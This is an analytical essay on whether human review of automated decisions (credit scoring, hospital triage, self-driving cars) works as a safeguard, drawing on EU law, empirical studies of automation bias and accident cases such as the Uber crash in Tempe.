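Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is more useful to a victim who wants compensation. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, and can then recover the money from the provider if their contract allows it. In Vietnam, the dead patient's family could claim compensation from the hospital without showing that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The hospital would have a strong reason to negotiate a contract that lets it recover the money before it bought the software.

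California passed a law in 2026 on dismissals decided by AI alone. "Alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22. An employer could ask a manager to confirm each dismissal the software recommends, and a court would then have to decide whether the manager had considered the employee's case or only approved the recommendation.

### A loan refused on someone else's score

A self-employed plumber in an EU country applies to a bank for €8,000 to replace her van. The bank buys her score from a credit agency. It is 41, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 50. A loan officer, who has two minutes for each application, sees the number and the word "refuse" and confirms the refusal. To approve the loan, the officer would have to write a justification to her manager, which she has done twice in three years. None of them knows that the agency has attributed to the plumber an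 unpaid debt owed by a previous tenant at her address.

Since the bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the agency's calculation is itself an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and the agency can't avoid its duties by saying that the bank decided. The agency has no contract with the plumber, so it will probably need her explicit consent or a national law that authorises the scoring and contains safeguards. It must give her meaningful information about the logic it used, correct the error and, if her right to human intervention applies, have someone look at her case.

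In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to her data. A list of factors or a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a broad description, which would probably not have met this standard.

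The bank chose the threshold, and it owes the plumber an account of that choice. It also has duties under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether she can repay, she can ask for human intervention, which includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view and a review of the decision. This right applies even when the processing isn't the sole basis for the decision, so the bank can't avoid it by saying that a loan officer took part. It therefore covers some of the cases that Article 22 excludes because a human was involved.

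From December 2027 the AI Act will add further duties. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, anyone who deploys a credit-rating system must first assess its effects on fundamental rights, including how humans will oversee it. But the Act may divide responsibility between the agency and the bank less clearly than the SCHUFA ruling does. If the agency runs the model on its own computers and sells only the resulting score, the bank could argue that it doesn't use an AI system. The agency would then be both provider and deployer, while the bank would make the decision. Since Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of decisions "taken by the deployer", each company could claim that the article doesn't apply to it. The Court refused to accept a very similar gap in the SCHUFA case and might do so again, but the Act's wording doesn't settle the matter.

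The loan officer owes the plumber very little under any of these laws. Her duties are mainly to the bank, which must give her the means to carry them out if it wants her review to count. She has two minutes, one number and a manager who expects a written defence of every exception, so she lacks the information and much of the agency that the EDPS considers necessary. It would be unfair to expect her to discover the previous tenant's debt, but she might be at fault if the plumber had told her about the mix-up and she had confirmed the refusal without passing this on.

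To explain the refusal, someone has to establish both why the plumber scored 41 and why 41 wasn't enough, and nobody in this case holds all the evidence. The agency has the model, the plumber's data and the record of how the model produced her score. The bank has the plumber's application, the threshold of 50, its reasons for choosing that threshold, and figures on how often staff depart from the score. The loan officer has only her notes, if she made any, and whatever she remembers of the two minutes she spent on the decision.

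The plumber has to collect these pieces from companies that have little reason to help her. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that people can't challenge a decision if they can't see why it went against them. She should ask the bank for the agency's name, the threshold and a human review, and ask the agency for her data and an explanation of the score. The bank could make this easier if its contract required the agency to give the main reasons for every low score. The loan officer would then see an unpaid debt at the plumber's address and could ask her about it before refusing the loan.

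The bank can also fix the decision without waiting for the agency to correct its records. A reviewer who has the plumber's bank statements and tax returns might see that she can afford the loan and approve it despite the score. That would be the kind of human intervention Article 22 is meant to secure, because the reviewer would be judging the application on evidence other than the score.

Compensation is more doubtful. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of renting a van for three months. The GDPR does allow claims for financial loss if a company broke the rules and the breach caused the loss. The agency's false record helps the plumber make such a claim. If the record had been accurate and both companies had followed the rules, she would have had no such claim, even if she would have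 repaid in full.

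## Does human review work as a safeguard?

The plumber's best hope was a reviewer who read her bank statements and saw that the score was wrong. Legislators count on such reviewers when they require human oversight. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that most reviewers can't do what legislators expect of them, and that relying on them makes it easier to adopt bad software.

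### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies. Some forbid officials from relying on software alone to make decisions. Others require that officials be free to overrule the software, and the most demanding require human involvement to be meaningful. Green thinks these policies share two flaws.

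One problem with human review is that people can't perform the oversight it requires. They often follow the software's bad advice and overrule its good advice, so letting them overrule it doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate. The experiments available to Green gave little evidence that people spot more mistakes when the software explains its output, though many policymakers had hoped they would.

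A policy of human oversight also makes faulty software look acceptable. A hospital board with doubts about the triage software might buy it anyway, because a nurse will check every ranking. The vendor might test it less thoroughly for the same reason. If a patient then dies, both can point out that the nurse made the final decision. A review that catches nothing can therefore do harm, because without it the board might have rejected the software.

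Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies make products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase suits a robot, whose sensors send information to a controller that sends instructions back. When a bank refuses a loan, nothing comparable goes back to the sources of the data. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

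Green proposes that institutions answer that question in two stages before they use the software. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any human oversight it plans with empirical evidence. It would then have to submit these justifications to democratic public review, and could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval.

If the triage hospital were publicly run, its board would have to show that nurses with forty seconds per patient catch enough wrong rankings to make their review worthwhile, not just state that a nurse would approve each one. If they didn't, the board would have to give them more time, find better software or stop using software to rank patients.

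The proposal has drawbacks. A review can take months, during which patients depend on a method that may be worse than the software. The public may also struggle to judge a technical study, and a determined agency could commission a favorable one. But Green's first stage would be useful even without the second, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to rely on reviewers.

### Nine jobs for one person

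Testing whether human review works requires knowing what it is for, and *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers rarely specify its purpose. The paper counts anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as a human in the loop, a broader definition than Baum and Laux's, and identifies nine roles that such a person may have.

The nurse at the hospital might be there to correct the software's mistakes, take over when it breaks down, give patients reasons, or respect their dignity by giving them a person to deal with. She might also be there so that someone is accountable, or as a symbol that the hospital has done something about the risks. Finally, she might be there to slow the process down, to help patients use the system, or because the hospital wants to preserve her job.

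The powers a human reviewer needs depend on her job. To correct mistakes, she must be able to change the software's rankings. To give honest reasons for a ranking, she must know how the software reached it, but she needn't be able to change it. If she is there only to take the blame, she just has to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state which job they intend the reviewer to do, or to make the organisations that build and use the systems state it.

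People may also have a motive to misdescribe the reviewer's job. A professional body that wants to protect its members' jobs can say that they are needed to catch errors. If that is untrue, patients might be safer with better software and fewer reviewers. The body could still argue honestly for keeping the jobs, but it would have to admit that patients might be less safe as a result.

Policymakers' usual mistake is to add a person to supply the common sense that software lacks, and expect to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, instruments showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor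 core. The staff acted on the readings they had and uncovered the core.

A poor display also contributed to a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John McCain. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Crew members could then transfer the steering from one station to another by accident. The screens showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station.

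Correcting mistakes is the job that legislators most often seem to want done, and researchers can measure how well people do it.

### What reviewers get right and wrong

In 2019 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published an experiment with more than 500 online workers. The workers read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were. The scores also led them to predict higher risks for black defendants and lower risks for white ones.

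*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together tended to reduce performance when the task was to make a decision and improve it when the task was to create something, such as a text.

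Whether combining people with AI helped also depended on which was more accurate alone. In one task, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In another task, people identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they identified 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine's advice is bad. If so, reviewers are least able to help when the machine is better at the task than they are.

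The better of the two is a demanding standard of comparison. The combinations usually did better than people alone, so nurses with triage software may well do better than nurses without it. That is a reason for a hospital to buy the software, but not to require a nurse to approve its decisions. To justify that requirement, the hospital would have to compare nurses using the software against the software alone.

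All those experiments are more than three years old, and many used AI that is now obsolete. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) keeps the comparison up to date by using AI agents to find new studies, extract the results and recalculate the average, with minimal human involvement. In its October 2026 version, combinations of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. If the agents read the studies correctly, this suggests that the problem remains when newer studies are included. It isn't evidence that the problem has got worse, because this interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one.

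### Following the machine into error

Automation bias helps explain these results. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

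Training people to be sceptical may not be enough. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported as a preprint in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them, among other things, to judge its output critically. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it casts doubt on the idea that teaching reviewers about automation bias protects them from it.

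Officials don't always trust a machine more than they trust a person. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms. The finding also doesn't show whether participants relied too much on both kinds of advice.

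Reviewers may also get worse at the job as they do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them with the unusual cases that demand the most skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

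That study, published in 2025, was observational. The doctors were also doing more colonoscopies by then, and the patients they examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. But if the loss is real, anyone who relies on human review has a serious problem. A hospital might test its nurses when it installs the triage software, find that they catch many errors, and still rely on that result two years later, when they catch fewer.

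### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers err both by letting wrong decisions through and by overturning correct ones. The second mistake is easy to overlook, but reviewers usually have more chances to make it, because far more decisions are correct than wrong.

Human review can add more errors than it corrects, even when reviewers rarely overturn a correct decision. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, so they correct 80 and miss 120. They also overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 new errors. The total is now 218, which is 18 more than there would have been without review.

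To find the break-even point, let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *b* the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per decision on average and adds *b* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the total only if

*c* × *e* > *b* × (1 − *e*)

Dividing both sides by *b* × *e* gives

*c* / *b* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

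Human review reduces errors only if the number of times likelier reviewers are to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one exceeds the machine's ratio of correct to wrong decisions. In the example, reviewers overturn 40% of wrong decisions and 1% of correct ones, so the first number is 40. The machine is right 98% of the time and wrong 2% of the time, a ratio of 49, so review adds slightly more errors than it removes. It would start to help if the machine's error rate rose above about 2.4%.

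As the machine becomes more accurate, the right side grows. The same reviewers would have these effects on machines of different quality:

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review | Value of *c* / *b* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 690 | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 395 | 19 |
| 2% | 200 | 218 | 49 |
| 1% | 100 | 159 | 99 |

With the best machine in the table, these reviewers increase the number of errors by more than half. A hospital could reasonably introduce human review with its first triage software and find, several versions later, that the review had become harmful even though the nurses were as skilled as before.

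In practice, the nurses may get worse at catching errors. At an error rate of 1%, a nurse sees 99 correct rankings for every wrong one, and Crootof and colleagues list sustained vigilance among the tasks people are known to do badly. The errors that remain after years of improvement may also be harder to spot. If a machine had a 2% error rate and the nurses caught only 20% of its errors, the total would rise to 258.

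At the other extreme, a system can be so inaccurate that nearly any review would be better than none. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, often without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the automated accusations were wrong. At that rate, even reviewers who were ten times as likely to reject a true accusation as a false one would have reduced the number of errors. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, so the agency's review wasn't much of a safeguard. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

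The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. In the example, review removes 80 errors and adds 98, but it would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were, on average, about a quarter more harmful than the ones it added. At the triage desk, moving a healthy patient up makes other people wait longer, while leaving a sick one at the bottom can be fatal. The hospital could therefore let a nurse raise a patient's priority on her own but require a second opinion to lower it. If she raised too many patients, however, urgent ones would have to wait behind them.

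### What the experiments leave out

Defenders of human review can accept this arithmetic and dispute the numbers that go into it. How many errors reviewers catch depends on how long they have, what they can see, whether they formed their own opinion first, and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine. A poor result from a badly designed review therefore counts against the design and doesn't show that people can't do better.

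Time is the most obvious constraint on human reviewers. Green told the Financial Times that the people who oversee Google's Gmail account bans have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, which is less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

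*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human review can fail and finds that many failures result from technical design choices outside the reviewer's control. For example, a nurse can't tell that a ranking was based on another patient's blood test if her screen doesn't show whose test it was.

Experiments can also remove the advantage that people have in real life. In many of them, the participant reads only the few facts that the algorithm used, whereas a triage nurse can learn more if she leaves her screen and looks at the patient. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate, even if she is no better at statistics than the software. So a reviewer is most likely to be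 useful when she has information that the machine lacks.

This is a good reply to the claim that review can never work, but Green's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He asks for evidence that a particular arrangement works before an agency relies on it, and the defenders' list of conditions is a reason to demand that evidence. The Polish advisers and Australian officials had the formal power to overrule their systems, but they did not meet those conditions.

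### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Some of the nine jobs don't require the reviewer to reduce errors. The plumber, for instance, also wants reasons and a chance to dispute the refusal. Human involvement may also affect whether people accept a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in which people considered decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

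A reviewer can also make a decision seem legitimate without improving it. If she invents a plausible reason for a ranking she doesn't understand, the family may accept a false explanation. Her review helps them contest the decision only if she knows the real reasons for it or can reconsider the case herself.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments from dignity. According to the stronger one, letting a machine make an important decision about a person treats her as an object, and a human decision-maker prevents this simply by being human. Susienka argues something similar, but she also requires the decision-maker to make the decision her own. According to the weaker argument, dignity requires that someone consider the person's circumstances and give her a chance to object. This argument is easier to turn into a rule and easier to test, because an inspector can check whether someone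 did these things.

If these are the reasons for review, the people affected should know how many more errors it causes. In the example with 10,000 decisions, a community might accept 18 more errors so that a person considered every case. Those errors would be much harder to defend if the person only clicked "approve", since nobody would gain respect or an explanation.

Appeals may avoid much of this conflict. Someone who knows that a debt isn't hers is more likely to appeal than someone whose record is correct, so wrong decisions are probably more common among appeals than among decisions in general. That makes it easier for reviewers to correct at least as many decisions as they spoil, and they can also hear from the person concerned. But appeals don't help people who don't know that software has judged them, don't have time to appeal or, like the triage patient, die before they can complain.

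### Designs that help

The same reasoning suggests sending reviewers the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine with 200 errors in 10,000 decisions can flag 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 100 of the errors. Reviewers who look only at the flagged cases catch 40 errors and overturn 9 correct decisions. This reduces the total number of errors to 169, compared with 218 when the same people reviewed everything. They may do even better, because they have ten times as long for each case. However, they never see the 100 errors that the machine did not flag.

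A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, MASAI, supports this kind of design. Software scored the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, as is standard in much of Europe. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025, on about 106,000 women, that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 without it, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that radiologists working with AI can get better results than two radiologists without it, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed, because it didn't test the software alone.

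Another design makes people judge before they see the machine's prediction. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which each participant predicted the risk posed by 50 defendants. One group saw the algorithm's prediction after making each of their own, and could then revise theirs. Another group saw it only when a learned policy estimated that it would probably help. People made better predictions with this selective advice than when they saw advice every time. A further group received advice exactly when the algorithm's prediction was closer to the truth than their own. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

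At the hospital, the nurse could record her priority for each patient, and the software could alert her only if its priority differed greatly from hers. She would keep practising her skill, and the family could later see what she had decided before any alert. But this would save less of her time.

The graders in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred strategies that used their expertise. Some looked for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade too generously, and others concentrated on borderline cases. They wanted to be told clearly what they were responsible for, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something, and to have contact with other reviewers. These were opinions from four small groups, and the researchers did not show that such changes would lead people to catch more errors. But bored reviewers are unlikely to stay alert for long, so the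 changes are worth testing.

Any hospital could run such a test on its own staff. It could mix old cases with known outcomes into a training version of the queue, then count how many wrong rankings the nurses correct and how many right ones they change. With those two figures and the software's error rate, the hospital can check the break-even condition. It should repeat the test after each software update, because a better version raises the standard the nurses have to meet. It should also repeat the test every year or so, because the nurses' skills may have declined.

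## Who gets blamed when a supervised system fails?

If a hospital never tests whether its nurses catch the software's wrong rankings, it may discover only after a patient dies that they miss most of them. By then the record has a nurse's name beside the ranking, while the people who chose the software, the staffing and the screen are harder to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person nearest to a failed automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person can take the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

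### How an operator comes to absorb the blame

One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where operators misled by their instruments shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But the plant's managers had made errors too. They had ignored a filter that kept clogging and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish observes that "human error" in accident reports usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designer's.

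Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace the sensors on that model and this plane still had the old ones.

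Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. Under their standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's error.

After the Therac-25 overdoses, by contrast, one newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to trace the fault before the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that attract immediate publicity.

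Elish writes about how the press and the public see blame, and leaves legal liability aside. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Calling someone a moral crumple zone also implies that the person had too little control to deserve the blame they got, which has to be checked for each accident. That claim is only partly true in the best-known case involving a self-driving car.

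### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and it doesn't assign fault.

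Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Uber forbade operators to use their phones, and Vasquez had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times.

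Her lawyers gave a different account, in which she still wasn't watching the road. They said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

Uber controlled almost everything else. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a cyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers, although operators told investigators that they met them routinely. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had designed it to avoid sudden stops after false alarms. Even after that second, the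 design ruled out emergency braking because braking could no longer prevent the crash, only make it less severe.

The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system. Uber's engineers set it to switch off whenever their own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

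Uber also caught 18 operators looking at their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period it stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

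The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

The legal consequences were much more lopsided. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), but no prosecutor charged the company with a crime. The county's prosecutors, who had worked with Uber before, passed the case to a neighbouring county, where the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Jones Day (2019) notes that the office gave no further reasons. The office may have thought that Uber had been careful enough, or only that it couldn't prove a crime.

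The case then went back to the first county, whose prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

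Elish wrote before these charges, but the outcome supports part of her argument, since only Vasquez, the nearest human, got a criminal record. Within about a week of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, two months before the NTSB published its first findings about the software. Police later called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019). They meant that Vasquez could have avoided it, but Uber could also have avoided it by making different decisions.

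Yet Vasquez had more control than the word "crumple" suggests. She could have prevented the crash by doing her job, and nothing about the car made her look away. It was fair to blame her for that. But the criminal case left out that Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly. The NTSB cites research in which people monitoring a system become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. After Herzberg died, Uber adopted safeguards that would have been useful before the crash. It put a second operator back in the car, kept Volvo's braking switched on, and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds.

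### A jury divides the blame

A civil case over a Tesla shows another way to treat a distracted driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and had his foot on the accelerator as he reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

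McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it hadn't designed the system for, had monitored their attention poorly, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and his foot on the pedal had overridden the car's speed control. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

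In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury thought the driver was more responsible than the company, but still made the company answer for what only it could control. Tesla, not McGee, decided which roads Autopilot would work on and how soon it would react to an inattentive driver. Tesla couldn't stop him from dropping his phone, but it could expect that some drivers would drop theirs. It also gave drivers mixed messages. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Autopilot was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", though in the same statement he also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

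The kind of proceeding probably explains much of the difference from Tempe. A civil jury in Florida can divide fault by percentages, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime. Drivers of partly automated cars face prosecution too. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people, and in 2022 prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter.

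### How responsible supervisors feel

Courts judge the people who supervise machines, and those people also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants each watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signaled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

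Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one, because a simulated AI greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

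Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less, although every group saw the same videos and instruments. Their decisions in the first nine rounds were faster and more accurate, as expected, since their only button was the correct one. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility.

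The restriction therefore improved decisions only when it left people nothing to decide, which was also when they felt less responsible. A hospital would face the same trade-off if it let the triage nurse confirm the software's ranking but not change it. The queue might move faster, but it would be odd to present her as the person who had decided. In the experiment, the option to reject everything gave participants little real choice. They used it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing to act couldn't save the drone.

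The tenth round is more troubling, because nobody could have prevented that crash, yet people who had been given several actions felt more responsible for it than people who had been given one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have, even though it couldn't change the outcome. An employer could exploit this by giving reviewers several options that don't work. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them shouldn't satisfy the law.

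The restriction's effect on blame for the AI is less clear. The paper's abstract reports no change between the groups, but its analysis finds a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

The participants weren't trained drone operators, no real drone crashed, and nobody faced a grieving family or a disciplinary hearing. Each responsibility rating also came from a single statement about the participant's own feelings. A person can feel guilty for something she couldn't have prevented, or feel nothing about something that was her fault, so the experiment can't show who deserved blame.

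### Whom observers blame

Other people may judge a supervisor quite differently. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports two experiments on a case almost identical to the invented one. In this version, the hospital's IT staff had designed the system. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff, and the board that commissioned it.

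In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions and much less responsible in the third, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when the nurse had no control, by at least 0.73 standard deviations. Ratings of the AI stayed about the same across all three versions.

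Lawyers and engineers think the difference between approving a decision and being able to veto it matters, but these participants hardly noticed it. They may have been right, because both nurses could have saved the patient, and how good a chance each had to do so depends little on whether a ranking takes effect when the nurse doesn't respond.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital met the tracking and tracing conditions. Roughly, these require that the system respond to the right reasons and that someone understand it well enough to answer for it. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the hospital failed to meet the conditions. The effects were statistically clear but small. With the other factors set aside, they accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Blame for the nurse didn't measurably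 change.

The failures higher up added blame for the people responsible for them but took none away from the nurse. This is some of the best evidence for Elish's idea, because the experimenters varied the quality of control while keeping the death the same. A nurse working with a badly controlled system may have much less chance of preventing a death, but people seem to blame her as if she had the usual chance.

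Another possible explanation for the result is that participants thought a nurse should examine the patient however bad the software is, which would make their judgement consistent. They were also reading short stories, without the evidence and arguments that a jury hears. According to the abstract, the study includes more scenarios, with 3,700 participants in total, which should show whether the pattern holds outside hospitals.

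*In the loop, out of sync* suggests that rules about responsibility should fit ordinary intuitions, since people may otherwise see them as arbitrary and be less willing to comply. That concern is a reason to explain the rules well but a poor reason to copy the intuitions, because a law that blamed nurses regardless of how well the hospital had equipped them would make a common bias official policy.

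### The reviewers behind an insurer's algorithm

In the American health insurance case over nH Predict, the company has so far defended itself by pointing to the staff closest to the decisions. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used it for patients on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. Staff handled each case between the estimate and the decision to stop paying.

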